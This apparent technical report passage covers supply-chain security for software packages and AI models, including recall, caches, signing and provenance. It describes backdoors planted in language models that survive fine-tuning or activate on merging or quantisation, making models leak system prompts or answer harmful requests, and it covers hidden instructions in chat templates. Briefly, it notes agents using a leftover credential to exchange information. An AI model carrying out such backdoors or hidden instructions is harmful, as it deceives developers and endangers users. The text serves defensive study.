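*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor. The length of the input triggered the backdoor, which made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

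Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, a method that chooses a trigger so that the attacker's training and ordinary training push the weights in similar directions. Later fine-tuning therefore tends to strengthen the backdoor. The study found that techniques for preserving a model's earlier skills can also help the backdoor survive.

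Merging may weaken a backdoor. Suppose the original weights are B, the attacker's version is B + d, and an honest fine-tuned version is B + e. An equal merge of the two versions is:

B + d/2 + e/2

If someone merges a tampered model with an honest developer's model in equal parts, the merged model contains only half of the attacker's change, which may be too little to work. But the merge also adds half of the honest developer's change, and an attacker can design a backdoor that needs such an addition to become active.

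*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack, SMOKE, that is meant to stay inactive until somebody merges the model with another. It then makes the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers also checked whether other changes would activate the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version of the tampered model | Attack success without the trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
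|---|---|---|
| As released | 0% | 0% |
| After light fine-tuning | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| After quantisation to 8 bits | 72.5% | 91.67% |

The fine-tuning was one pass over 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate, so heavier training might have had more effect. Quantisation activated the backdoor, but it also damaged the model's refusals in general, as the 72.5% result without the trigger shows. Quantising an untampered Llama in the same way would show how much of that damage came from the attack.

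Other attacks deliberately exploit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can start with a malicious model and adjust its weights until it behaves well at full precision, without changing the value each weight rounds to. Anyone who quantises the harmless-looking model then recreates the malicious one. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, presents the first attack of this kind on GGUF, whose rounding is more complicated.

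Testing the full-precision model would not reveal such an attack. Scanning the hub might not reveal it either, because users can quantise a model on their own computers and never upload the result.

In distillation, a new model learns from the parent's outputs, so it can pick up a planted behaviour if those outputs show it. If the behaviour needs a rare trigger, the developer's prompts may never contain that trigger, and the new model would have no examples of the behaviour to copy.

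The experiments with planted weights all took place in laboratories. The malicious uploads found on Hugging Face in 2026 used code, templates, attached programs or instructions to run a script. Someone may still have planted behaviour in a public model's weights without being detected. Düzgün's scanner, for example, doesn't look for that kind of tampering.

### A copy that outlived the takedown

Hugging Face disabled all five models from Düzgün's scan, but Faisal reported on 28 November that a copy of one timdedid model was still in Ollama's public library, with its malicious template intact. He doesn't say who put it there or how many people downloaded it.

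Hugging Face can't delete files from another company's service or from companies' private registries, which often take in models from public hubs, according to Pillar Security. Someone has to tell the operators of each what to look for.

If Hugging Face shared the digests of withdrawn files, other services could automatically block uploads of exact copies. An uploader could get around this by changing one word of the template, so the services would also need to search for the malicious text. This is practical for GGUF files because a scanner can read the template without downloading the whole model.

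A takedown can also make descendants harder to find. Once a hub has removed a model's page and files, outsiders may have nothing to compare with a suspected descendant. The hub could avoid this by keeping the model's digests and a fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprints that Bin Adil and Aamir use are only about 1.5 megabytes each, and storing one doesn't require keeping the harmful model available.

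### Recalling a base model

Suppose a hub withdraws a base model that has 40 fine-tuned versions, each with five quantised copies. That leaves 240 other files to trace (40 + 40 × 5), and none of them has the base model's digest.

The obvious place to start is the `base_model` field on Hugging Face, in which uploaders can name a model's parent. But the field is optional, and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. If each of the 240 files had a 30% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the search would go like this:

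1. Of the 40 fine-tuned versions, 12 name the base model.
2. Those 12 have 60 quantised copies, of which 18 name their parent.
3. The search finds 30 files and misses 210.

The 30% figure is probably too low for this purpose, because it includes models that have no parent to name. But even if 90% of models named their parent, the search would find 36 fine-tuned versions and 162 quantised copies, and miss 42 files. When a fine-tuned version doesn't name its parent, the search also misses the five quantised copies made from it.

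Quantised copies are hard even to list. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single marker for them on Hugging Face, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit". *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, excludes GGUF copies from its count of derivatives. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring adoption, but if the 200 quantised copies in this example were GGUF files, the count would omit all of them.

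Models made from other models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its descendant's. About 30% of descendants had cards with wording that suggested a program had written them. Automatic cards could improve the records, since a training program can fill in the name of the parent model it loaded.

The `base_model` field gives an organisation and a model, but no commit. If an attacker had altered the base model for one week, the field wouldn't show which of the 40 developers had downloaded it during that week. A better record would include the exact commit or digest of the parent, or of every parent if the model was merged.

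Developers can also hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In such cases the weights can provide evidence missing from the records. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and compares this sample with fingerprints of known base models. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches in 107 incorrect pairings.

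Zero errors in 107 attempts is a good result, but the test was small, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. At that rate, a search of 2.9 million models would produce roughly 80,000 false matches. The search would also take one machine about 11 years, at two minutes per model. The tool is better suited to checking a list of suspects, since 240 files would take eight hours.

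Comparing weights has other limits in a recall:

- It can't trace distilled models, because they contain none of the parent's weights.
- Close relatives can be hard to tell apart. A model made from one version of Mistral-7B may match another version just as well.
- Merged models need extra work. *Witness Overlap* (2026) correctly worked out which model came first in all 37 parent-child pairs it tested after 8-bit quantisation, but its method doesn't identify the models that went into a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate each parent's share, but only if the user supplies a list of possible parents.
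- Long lines of descent are largely untested. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) used five families that the researchers had built themselves, including one made specifically to test depth, which went only three levels down.

After finding the 240 files, the hub still has to decide which are dangerous. If the attacker changed the base model's template, reviewers can read the template in each file. If the attacker planted a backdoor in the weights and investigators know the trigger, they can test each model with it, but one attempt may not be enough. A backdoor that works 40% of the time, as in *MetaBackdoor*, has about a 95% chance of activating at least once in six independent attempts. Investigators would have to test the quantised copies separately, because quantisation can activate a backdoor that is inactive in the parent.

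If nobody knows the trigger, passing a test is weak evidence that a file is clean. The cautious choice is then to withdraw all 240 files. The 40 developers would have to repeat their fine-tuning from a clean base model and make new quantised copies.

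## Package caches and mirrors

Package caches and public mirrors can protect users when the original file disappears or changes, but they can keep distributing a malicious file after the registry has deleted it.

### From request to stored copy

A typical cache handles a request in five steps:

1. **Lookup.** A developer's computer requests a package by name. If the request is for the newest version, the cache consults its saved list of versions or gets a fresh list from upstream, meaning the server it copies from.
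2. **Fetch.** If the cache doesn't have that version, it downloads the file from upstream.
3. **Storage.** It saves the file under its name and version, usually with a digest.
4. **Serving.** It sends the stored copy to everyone who requests that version later, normally without downloading it again.
5. **Expiry.** The list of versions soon goes out of date, so the cache refreshes it often. The file for a given version isn't supposed to change, so the cache may keep it for years.

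Google's mirror for the Go programming language follows this pattern. Conrod's *Life of a Go module* explains that Go's tools look for a package first on the developer's own machine, then on the mirror, and finally in the original source repository. According to the Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database*, the mirror keeps package files whenever possible, but its information about versions can take up to 30 minutes to refresh. It stores only a temporary copy of some packages, such as those for which it can't identify a suitable licence.

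LiteLLM's October breach shows how a package cache can both protect builds and prolong an attack. If a company's cache had stored the previous, clean version the day before, builds pinned to that version would have received the clean file throughout the attack. But if one developer had requested the newest version at noon, 21 minutes after the malicious release appeared, the cache would have stored the malicious release too. It could then have kept serving that file for months after PyPI removed it.

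The Go Blog presents long-term storage as protection against dependencies that disappear. DeVault (2021) objects in *proxy.golang.org allows many Go packages to be silently broken* that an author who removes a version probably had a good reason.

### A malicious module on Google's mirror

In November 2021, Google's mirror stored a malicious Go module (a package that developers download as a unit). The module was still available in February 2025, when Boychenko (2025) described it in *Go Supply Chain Attack* for the security company Socket.

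The attacker named the module boltdb-go/bolt to imitate boltdb/bolt, a popular database. Version 1.3.1 contained a backdoor that started when a program opened a database. Once the mirror had stored this version, the attacker moved its Git tag on GitHub to clean code. Anyone who read the repository then saw nothing wrong, while Go's tools kept downloading the malicious copy from the mirror. Boychenko counts 8,367 packages that depend on the genuine database but gives no figure for users of the imitation.

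Replacing the code on GitHub didn't help users because the mirror treats a version as permanent. Go's public checksum database would also have kept users who bypassed the mirror from getting the clean code. Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed the database in *Proposal* to stop code from changing unexpectedly. It records the digest of each version the first time anyone uses it, and Go's tools reject any different file under that version. The recorded digest was for the malicious code, so a direct download of the clean code would have failed with an error.

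In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda disputes the common description of this attack as an exploit of the mirror's cache. He blames GitHub's web pages, which display whatever a tag points to now without checking that it matches what Go's tools install. That explains how the attacker deceived reviewers, and similar deception happens on npm, where a malicious package can link to a harmless repository. But this version also needed the mirror, because without it, moving the tag would have stopped the malicious code from reaching new users.

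The module stayed on the mirror for more than 38 months, but less than a week of that came after it was reported. Socket told GitHub and Google about it on 30 January 2025, according to Snyk, and it was still available when Boychenko published on 4 February. The next day the Go team's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed all its versions as malicious, and an automated test recorded in the Go team's *x/vulndb* (2025) found that the mirror no longer had it. TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online* carries Google's confirmation of the removal, dated 7 February.

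Google's quick removal was an exception to its usual practice. In *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?*, Binet (2021) asked how to delete unwanted versions, and Conrod replied that this usually wasn't possible. The Go team ruled out removal requests entirely in an earlier version of its page. The current version omits that statement and gives an address for reporting malicious modules. Publishers can also "retract" a version, though attackers have no reason to retract their own malware. Retraction hides the version from Go's tools but leaves it available to projects that already depend on it.

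Google's removal didn't delete the copies in companies' own caches. The checksum database keeps a file's digest after the mirror drops the file, so those copies still pass a digest check. To find them, administrators have to search for the module by name or compare their stored packages with the vulnerability database.

### Private and public packages under one name

Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them in a private registry. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider could replace these packages without breaking into the registry, an attack called dependency confusion.

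Suppose a company has an internal package called acme-billing, at version 1.4. An attacker publishes a package with the same name on PyPI and labels it version 99. If the company's build server checks both the internal registry and PyPI and takes the highest version, it installs the attacker's package. Python's pip did this when a developer added a private registry with the `--extra-index-url` option (Willison, 2021). Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same problem for packages that companies refer to by name alone.

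Birsan got his test code into 35 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

One remedy is to give pip a single source with `--index-url`. CNCF TAG Security's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* notes that companies had to make such changes separately for each repository or build, and that it was unclear whether every package manager had an equivalent option. The single source is often the company's own cache. If that cache combines private and public packages and prefers the highest version, it has the same problem. The cache has to reserve internal names so that it never looks for them on a public registry.

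### Tags that change between checks

A cache has to check from time to time which image a movable container tag such as "latest" points to.

Four of LiteLLM's image tags pointed to malicious images for 154 minutes in October. A cache that checked them every hour would have fetched a bad image, then replaced it at the first check after the repair. A cache that checked once a day would have had an 11% chance (154/1,440) of fetching a bad image, but if it had, it would have served that image for 24 hours. The average exposure is 154 minutes in both cases. Checking less often makes exposure rarer but longer, which gives an administrator who hears about the attack more chance to cut it short.

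Pinning to a digest avoids this problem. A company can also create its own tag, such as "approved", and move it only after reviewing a new image.

### Build caches shared with outsiders

CI services also keep build caches, which save files from one job, such as downloaded packages, so that later jobs can run faster. If a job that runs an outsider's code can write to the same cache as the release job, the outsider can plant files that the release job will later use.

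This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. On 10 May an attacker copied the TanStack Router repository under another name and opened a pull request that looked harmless.
2. TanStack's CI settings used a GitHub trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs a job with the main repository's permissions even when the proposed change comes from an outsider. The job ran the attacker's code, which put malicious files in the shared build cache.
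3. On 11 May maintainers merged some unrelated changes. The release job started and restored the malicious files from the cache.
4. The malware obtained a short-lived publishing token from the release job and used it to upload packages to npm.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that nobody had modified the publishing job's instructions, so a review of those instructions would have found nothing. Outside researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes, but TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

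TanStack also emptied its build caches, because removing the compromised packages from npm would not have stopped the next release job from restoring the same files. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud wave, according to Lushbinary's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. It also affected Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, which reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

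The danger was already public. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) demonstrated it on the repository of Angular, a popular web framework, and advised projects never to run untrusted code in the context of the main branch if other jobs there use the cache. In May 2025, Lupin & Holmes reported a similar weakness in GraphQL-JS, a package that had over 16 million weekly downloads, and described it in *We Hacked the npm Supply Chain of 36 Million Weekly Installs* (2025).

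Six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub changed the default so that jobs which outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would have blocked step 2. The disruption is modest, since an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving its files to the cache. Projects that want faster builds can fill the cache from a separate job that only trusted people can start.

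The change doesn't cover every route that Khan described. A tampered dependency can also run inside a trusted job, which can still write to the cache. It could then plant files there for a release job that doesn't use the dependency.

### The cache server as a target

A package cache is itself a distribution point. It connects to public registries, often holds credentials for private ones, and supplies most of an organisation's build machines. In an otherwise closed network, it may also be the only server with an outside connection.

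Flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's widely used package cache, figured in the July 2026 incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed, and JFrog has since fixed them.

Installing such fixes takes more work when a company runs its own copy. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says JFrog updated its cloud service itself, while customers with their own servers had to install version 7.161. It also says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

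Those customers soon had to update again. As of 28 August, *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), from the Canadian government's cybersecurity agency, the Cyber Centre, lists another flaw in versions before 7.161.20. By 2 September the US agency CISA had added this flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and two more Artifactory flaws followed on 11 September. With each update, every build that needs the cache may have to wait while the cache restarts. Some companies avoid this by running a second server.

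### Controls and their costs

An **approved list** limits the cache to packages that somebody has reviewed. The reviewer has to read the file that the cache will serve, because the code for boltdb-go/bolt on GitHub was clean while the cached version contained a backdoor. If each of the 39 packages in the earlier invoicing example had six releases a year, they would need 234 reviews, or about 58 hours' work at 15 minutes each.

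The cache can also **hold new versions** for a few days before users receive them, which gives researchers time to find malware. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. If a cache downloads a version at the start of the wait, it has to check at the end whether the registry has withdrawn it, or it may release a file that was deleted days ago. The wait also delays ordinary bug fixes, and staff have to decide which updates are urgent enough to skip it.

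**Comparing stored files with upstream digests** can reveal changes made inside the cache, such as the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. As with Codecov's script, the digests have to come from a separate system, and a file that was malicious when published will still match. The comparison program could also list stored versions that upstream no longer offers, but someone would have to investigate each one because publishers withdraw versions for many harmless reasons.

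When a file turns out to be malicious, **removal by digest** blocks exact copies under any name or tag. Each altered version needs its own entry, so the TanStack attack would have required 84 entries. Any build pinned to a blocked version will fail until somebody changes the pin. The cache's download log can show which machines received the file, but administrators still have to clear the copies on those machines.

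Removing a package from a cache may not block it if build machines have general internet access. By default, Go tries the source repository when the mirror doesn't have a module. If a company puts its own cache first but keeps this fallback, deleting a module from the cache sends the next request to the source. Valsorda recommends turning the fallback off. A firewall that lets build machines reach only the cache, and lets the cache reach only approved registries, also prevents this. The drawback is that a developer who needs something from a new source has to wait for an administrator to add it.

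**Separate read and write rights** limit what a stolen credential can do. Most machines only need to download packages, so a separate account can upload the company's own releases, though this adds accounts to manage. JFrog reports that in the July incident the agents used a leftover upload credential to share information with one another, so unused accounts can also be a risk.

### A local store of model files

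The same controls work for a company's internal store of AI models, though large files and the extra parts of a model repository change the details:

| Control | How to apply it to models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Approve a specific commit, including its code, configuration, tokenizer and template | Somebody has to review every update, even a one-line change |
| Holding period | Scan the files, then check whether the hub has withdrawn the model | New models arrive late |
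| Digest comparison | Compare each file with the hub's digest for the same commit | The store has to read very large files in full |
| Removal by digest | Block the file, then trace any quantised or fine-tuned copies made from it | Staff have to record the parent of every copy |
| Separate rights | Let one import account write, and give the servers that run models read-only access | Staff can't quickly correct a file themselves |
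| No general internet route | Let only the import machine contact the hub | A model that tries to download missing files won't load |
| Prompt patching | Update the loading libraries as well as the store's own software | Staff have to test models with each new library version |

Storing models costs more than storing packages. Twenty models of 150 gigabytes each, with ten approved commits per model, would fill 30 terabytes if the store kept a full copy of every commit. Many commits change only a small file, such as the template, so the store can save space by keeping one copy of each distinct file. If each model's ten commits contained only two different sets of weights, this would reduce the total to about 6 terabytes.

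A bad template is harder to remove from a GGUF model, because blocking the file's digest also blocks the weights. The company then has to download or build a clean copy.

Model names can also cause dependency confusion. A company might store a private model as `acme/translator` without registering "acme" on Hugging Face. If the private model is missing and the loading software tries the hub next, it could receive a model from whoever has registered that name. The company could prevent this by registering the name itself or by turning off the software's access to the hub.

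## What signatures, build records and rebuilds can prove

Comparing cached files with the publisher's digests can reveal changes made in the cache, but not a file that was already malicious when the publisher released it. Checks on earlier steps cover who approved the file, which build system produced it, and whether the published source code produces that file.

### A digest from a separate system

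The simplest check compares the file's digest with one the user got through a different channel. This check exposed the Codecov attack. To get past it, an attacker has to change the second digest as well, or tamper with the file before anyone computes it.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends that Python developers list the digest of every package a project needs and run pip with `--require-hashes`. pip then refuses any file whose digest isn't on the list. According to Willison, pip 26.1 also added lockfiles. A lockfile records the exact packages a project uses, so later installations get the same ones.

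A digest does not show who made a file or how. Like any other form of pinning, the list protects a project from changes to the versions it already uses, but someone has to judge each new version by other means.

### Signatures and short-lived keys

To defeat a signature, an attacker needs the private key or a way to change the file before the key's owner signs it.

Traditional signing keys are valid for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lists the drawbacks: developers have to protect a key for all that time, re-sign everything before its certificate expires, and somehow tell every user if a thief gets hold of it. Sigstore's alternative is a key that exists only briefly. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes how a CI job uses one to sign a package:

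1. The job obtains a token from its identity provider, such as GitHub. The token proves which repository and which set of CI instructions the job belongs to.
2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates.
3. Fulcio checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the job's identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
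4. The job signs the package, records the signature in a second public log called Rekor, and throws the private key away.

The user's software then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate contains the expected identity, and that the signature matches the file. It also checks that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. An old private key is therefore of little use to a thief, because Rekor would give any new signature a date after the certificate had expired.

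This means an attacker has to take over an account or a service instead of stealing a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out what each takeover would allow:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One account with an identity provider | Sign anything that users trust this account to sign |
| The identity provider | Sign as any of its users |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone, though the false certificates appear in the public log |
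| Rekor | Make a late signature look valid, or deny that a genuine one exists |
| The root keys that identify Sigstore's own services | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services |

The logs help only if somebody monitors them, and Sigstore's *Security model* makes long-term trust in Rekor conditional on this. Sigstore provides a free program that watches for signatures under a chosen identity, so a project that knows when it plans to release can notice a signature it didn't expect. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's malicious October release came out at about 4:40 a.m. in California and that the company noticed it shortly before 6. If an automatic alert had woken someone, it might have saved most of that time.

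A valid signature proves only that the signer logged in under a certain identity at a certain time. The signer could be an intruder using a stolen account, and the software could be malicious.

LiteLLM moved to short-lived keys on 15 November 2026, but this wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because the hijacked pipeline would still have signed the malicious version, using a short-lived key.

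The change does spare LiteLLM's users from having to follow future key replacements, which are a nuisance. According to LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide*, they now need three rules for its container images:

- Images from before the malicious release on 21 October need the original key.
- Images from 24 October to 15 November need a replacement key.
- Later images need a certificate with the exact identity of LiteLLM's release job.

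After a signing key is replaced, users should reject anything newer that is signed with the old key. One tool that enforces such rules accepts an image if any single rule matches, so if an administrator forgets to delete the rule for the old key, a thief who has that key can still sign images that the tool will accept.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for distributing software updates safely even after someone steals a key. It divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

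- **Root** lists the keys for every role and how many of them have to sign.
- **Targets** lists the files that users may install, with their digests.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
- **Timestamp** identifies the latest snapshot and expires quickly, commonly after about a day.

The holders of the root keys rarely need them and can keep them offline. The timestamp key has to be on a server that signs something new every day, which makes it easier to steal. A thief who has only that key can't add a file to the targets list. The thief can at most make an old snapshot look current, which could keep users from getting security fixes for a while. An attacker who has no keys can block updates but can't hide this for long, because the user's software detects when the last timestamp expires.

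Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold one root key, that any two of them can approve a change, and that a thief copies Ben's key. Events could then go like this:

1. The thief writes a new root file that lists the thief's own keys and signs it with Ben's. The file has one valid signature, so users' software rejects it.
2. Ana and Chloe write version 2 of the root file, which replaces Ben's key with a new one for Dev. Both sign it.
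3. Users' software checks the file against the old rule (two of Ana, Ben and Chloe) and the new rule (two of Ana, Chloe and Dev). Ana's and Chloe's signatures satisfy both.
4. The software stops trusting Ben's old key. The thief now has to steal two of the three current keys.

A computer that was switched off during the change can catch up later by going through the root files one version at a time and checking each handover.

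Suppose three people each hold a signing key, and any two of them must sign. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, too few will be available to sign in about 0.7% of emergencies, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder still, but at least one person would be unreachable in about 14% of emergencies.

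These figures depend on the keys being independent. The accounts behind LiteLLM's two-engineer rule weren't independent, because one stolen token gave the attacker the others. Root keys kept on offline devices in different places are much closer to independent.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its services' keys. Its five root keys are spread across different organisations and countries or regions, and three of the five holders must sign a change. But TUF doesn't examine the software, so if enough honest keyholders approve a malicious file, users will install it.

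### Provenance records

Most provenance records use a format from in-toto, a framework for documenting how people and machines produce software. An in-toto statement contains the digests of one or more files, followed by facts about them. In a SLSA provenance record, those facts include the build system and the parameters it received, such as the source repository's address. The build system signs the statement.

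in-toto can also cover a whole production process. The project's owner specifies the steps in advance and who may carry out each one. Each step then records the digests of the files it received and the files it produced. If somebody changes a file between testing and packaging, the digests from the two steps won't match.

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify the record:

| Build level | What the record adds |
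|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists, but it may be easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the record, so later changes to the file or the record are detectable |
| 3 | The service also separates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps of the build |

Level 3 does not protect against someone who controls the build service itself, such as a malicious employee. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* therefore tells users to choose which build services to trust, and up to which level. Their software then checks the record's signature, compares the digest in the record with the file's, and compares the source repository and other parameters with the expected values.

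A registry can run these checks when a publisher uploads a package, which protects all its users. A user who repeats the checks can also detect tampering by someone inside the registry. A separate monitoring service can check packages too, but it prevents harm only if somebody acts on its alerts.

npm and PyPI publish signed records of this kind under the name "attestations". An npm provenance attestation links a package to a source commit and a CI job. PyPI's most basic attestation proves less. It confirms that an authorised publisher, such as a CI job in a particular repository, released the package and that nobody has changed it since. PyPI's own summary is that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it".

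### Independent rebuilds

A provenance record is still the build service's account of its own work. Somebody else can provide stronger evidence by building the same source code on another machine and comparing the results bit for bit. If the results are identical, the build is called "reproducible".

Small differences between builds can make the comparison fail even when the source code is the same. If a build writes the current time into the program, copies built at 14:02 and 14:05 will have different digests. The order in which a computer lists files and the name of the build folder can also change the digest. Developers avoid this by using the date of the last commit instead of the clock, sorting the files, and specifying the exact version of every tool.

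If a build is reproducible, anyone with the source and the same tools can repeat it and check that the output matches. To avoid detection, an attacker has to tamper with every rebuilder's machine in the same way, or with something the rebuilders all share, such as the source, the compiler or a dependency.

Comparing source files gives some of the same protection without a full rebuild. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes such a comparison by the security company SafeDep. The official tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to code labelled as version 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI more closely matched a commit made almost two hours later, but five files still differed.

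Four of the five files had gained a harmless line about a readme file, and earlier, clean releases had the same edit. The fifth, a settings file, had an extra line that made the build tool add the contents of a folder called "cook". That folder held the malware, and neither the public repository nor the source archive contained it.

The comparison exposed the attack, but a program that rejected any difference would also have rejected the clean version 1.106.2. A project has to make its clean releases match its source exactly before anyone can automate this check.

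### The checks applied to SolarWinds, Codecov and xz-utils

The table shows how each check would have turned out if the companies and projects had used it and customers had looked at the result:

| Check | SolarWinds | Codecov | xz-utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digest | Passes, because SolarWinds would have computed it after the tampering | Fails, which is how a customer found the attack | Passes, because Tan made the archive |
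| Signature | Passes with the company's real key | Fails, if the signing key is not in the same storage | Passes with Tan's real key |
| Provenance record | Passes, with the correct repository and build server | Fails, because the altered script has a different digest | Depends on whether users accept archives from a maintainer's own computer |
| Independent rebuild | Fails, if the second build server is clean | Fails, when compared with the script in the repository | Passes if both builds start from Tan's archive |

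Any of these checks could have detected the Codecov compromise, because the attacker changed a finished file. Customers would still have needed to run one before each use of the script.

For SolarWinds, only the rebuild would have exposed the change. Comparing digests between steps, as in-toto does, might have missed it too, because the malicious source file was in place only during compilation. Starting every build on a fresh machine would have made it harder for SUNSPOT to persist between builds, unless the attackers controlled the system that prepared those machines. Because Orion's source code was private, only SolarWinds or an outsider it trusted with the code could have done the rebuild.

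Rebuilding the xz package would not have exposed the backdoor, because the malicious instructions were in the source archive. If 100 volunteers had built the Debian package from that archive with identical tools, all 100 copies would have matched and contained the backdoor. Rebuilding the archive from the Git repository would have revealed the altered file. A rule that a hosted service must make every archive from public commits would also have exposed the attack, because an accurate provenance record for Tan's archive would have listed Tan's own computer.

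### A record with the wrong source

LiteLLM's October release shows why users have to decide in advance what a provenance record should contain. The build record that Help Net Security described was accurate, but it recorded that the pipeline had built the container image from a look-alike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of BerriAI/litellm.

A tool that checked only for a valid signature and a matching digest would therefore have accepted the image. To reject it, the tool would also have needed the correct name to compare it with. The Janssen Project, which makes open-source software for managing logins, gives its users a command in which they enter the expected repository and version tag. The checking program rejects a file if its record contains a different repository or tag.

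Users can get the correct name in several ways, according to SLSA:

- They can accept the source listed for the first version they install and raise an alarm if a later version has a different one. This would have worked for anyone who had an earlier LiteLLM record. It fails if the first version they see is malicious.
- The publisher can announce the correct source. The announcement then needs protection too, for example a rule that two people have to approve any change.
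- The package's name can contain the source's address, as it does in Go. An attacker who wants a different source then has to persuade users to request a different name.

Which field the user checks also matters. LiteLLM now tells users to require the identity of the release job in its project-releaser repository. That identity shows which CI instructions signed the image, but not where those instructions got the source code. In October the attacker changed the instructions in the releaser repository. If the altered job had run from the usual branch, its certificate would have carried the exact identity users now check for. Users would need to check the source repository as well.

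PyPI's basic attestation has the same gap. Someone who watched for a change of publisher would have seen LiteLLM's usual pipeline.

Even requiring the correct repository name might not have stopped this attacker. SLSA assumes that the attacker can't write to the source repository, but Jensen and Wang report that the intruder had owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker could have put the malware in BerriAI/litellm and produced a build record with the right repository name. But the change would then have been visible to the many people who watch that public repository. The attacker appears to have wanted to avoid notice, since they first tried to get the altered release instructions approved in the normal way and used the owner's token to switch off the protection only after that failed.

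### Signing a model

OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, published a format for signing AI models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a whole set of files. For a small language model, it works as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program lists every file in the model's folder.
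2. It computes a digest for each file and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature, and states whose signature to expect.
5. The user's program checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the list.

The list might look like this, with invented digests that show only the first four characters:

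| File | Digest in the signed list | Digest after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 9f2c | 9f2c |
| `config.json` | 41be | 41be |
| `tokenizer.json` | c07a | c07a |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 5d88 | e311 |

The attacker in this example has added a hidden instruction to the chat template. If the publisher had signed only the weights in the first row, the check would have passed. It would also have passed if the attacker had swapped "allow" and "deny" in the tokenizer or changed the configuration file to load new Python code. Because the publisher signed the full list, any of these changes makes the check fail. The checking program also has to reject files that aren't on the list, or it would miss a Python file that an attacker added.

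*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing only a model's weights didn't stop an attack that works through templates. Signing the complete set of files, including templates and configuration files, and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack by design. Open model hubs rarely sign the complete set, according to the study, because developers treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep editing. This lets them fix a typo in a template without a new signature, but templates are also one of the easiest places to hide an instruction.

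Checking who signed a file matters as much for models as for packages. The person behind the fake OpenAI privacy filter could have signed every file in the repository, and the signature would have been valid. Verification would have failed, however, for a user who specified OpenAI as the expected signer. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which introduced version 1.0 of the signing tool, therefore takes both the expected identity and the provider that confirms it.

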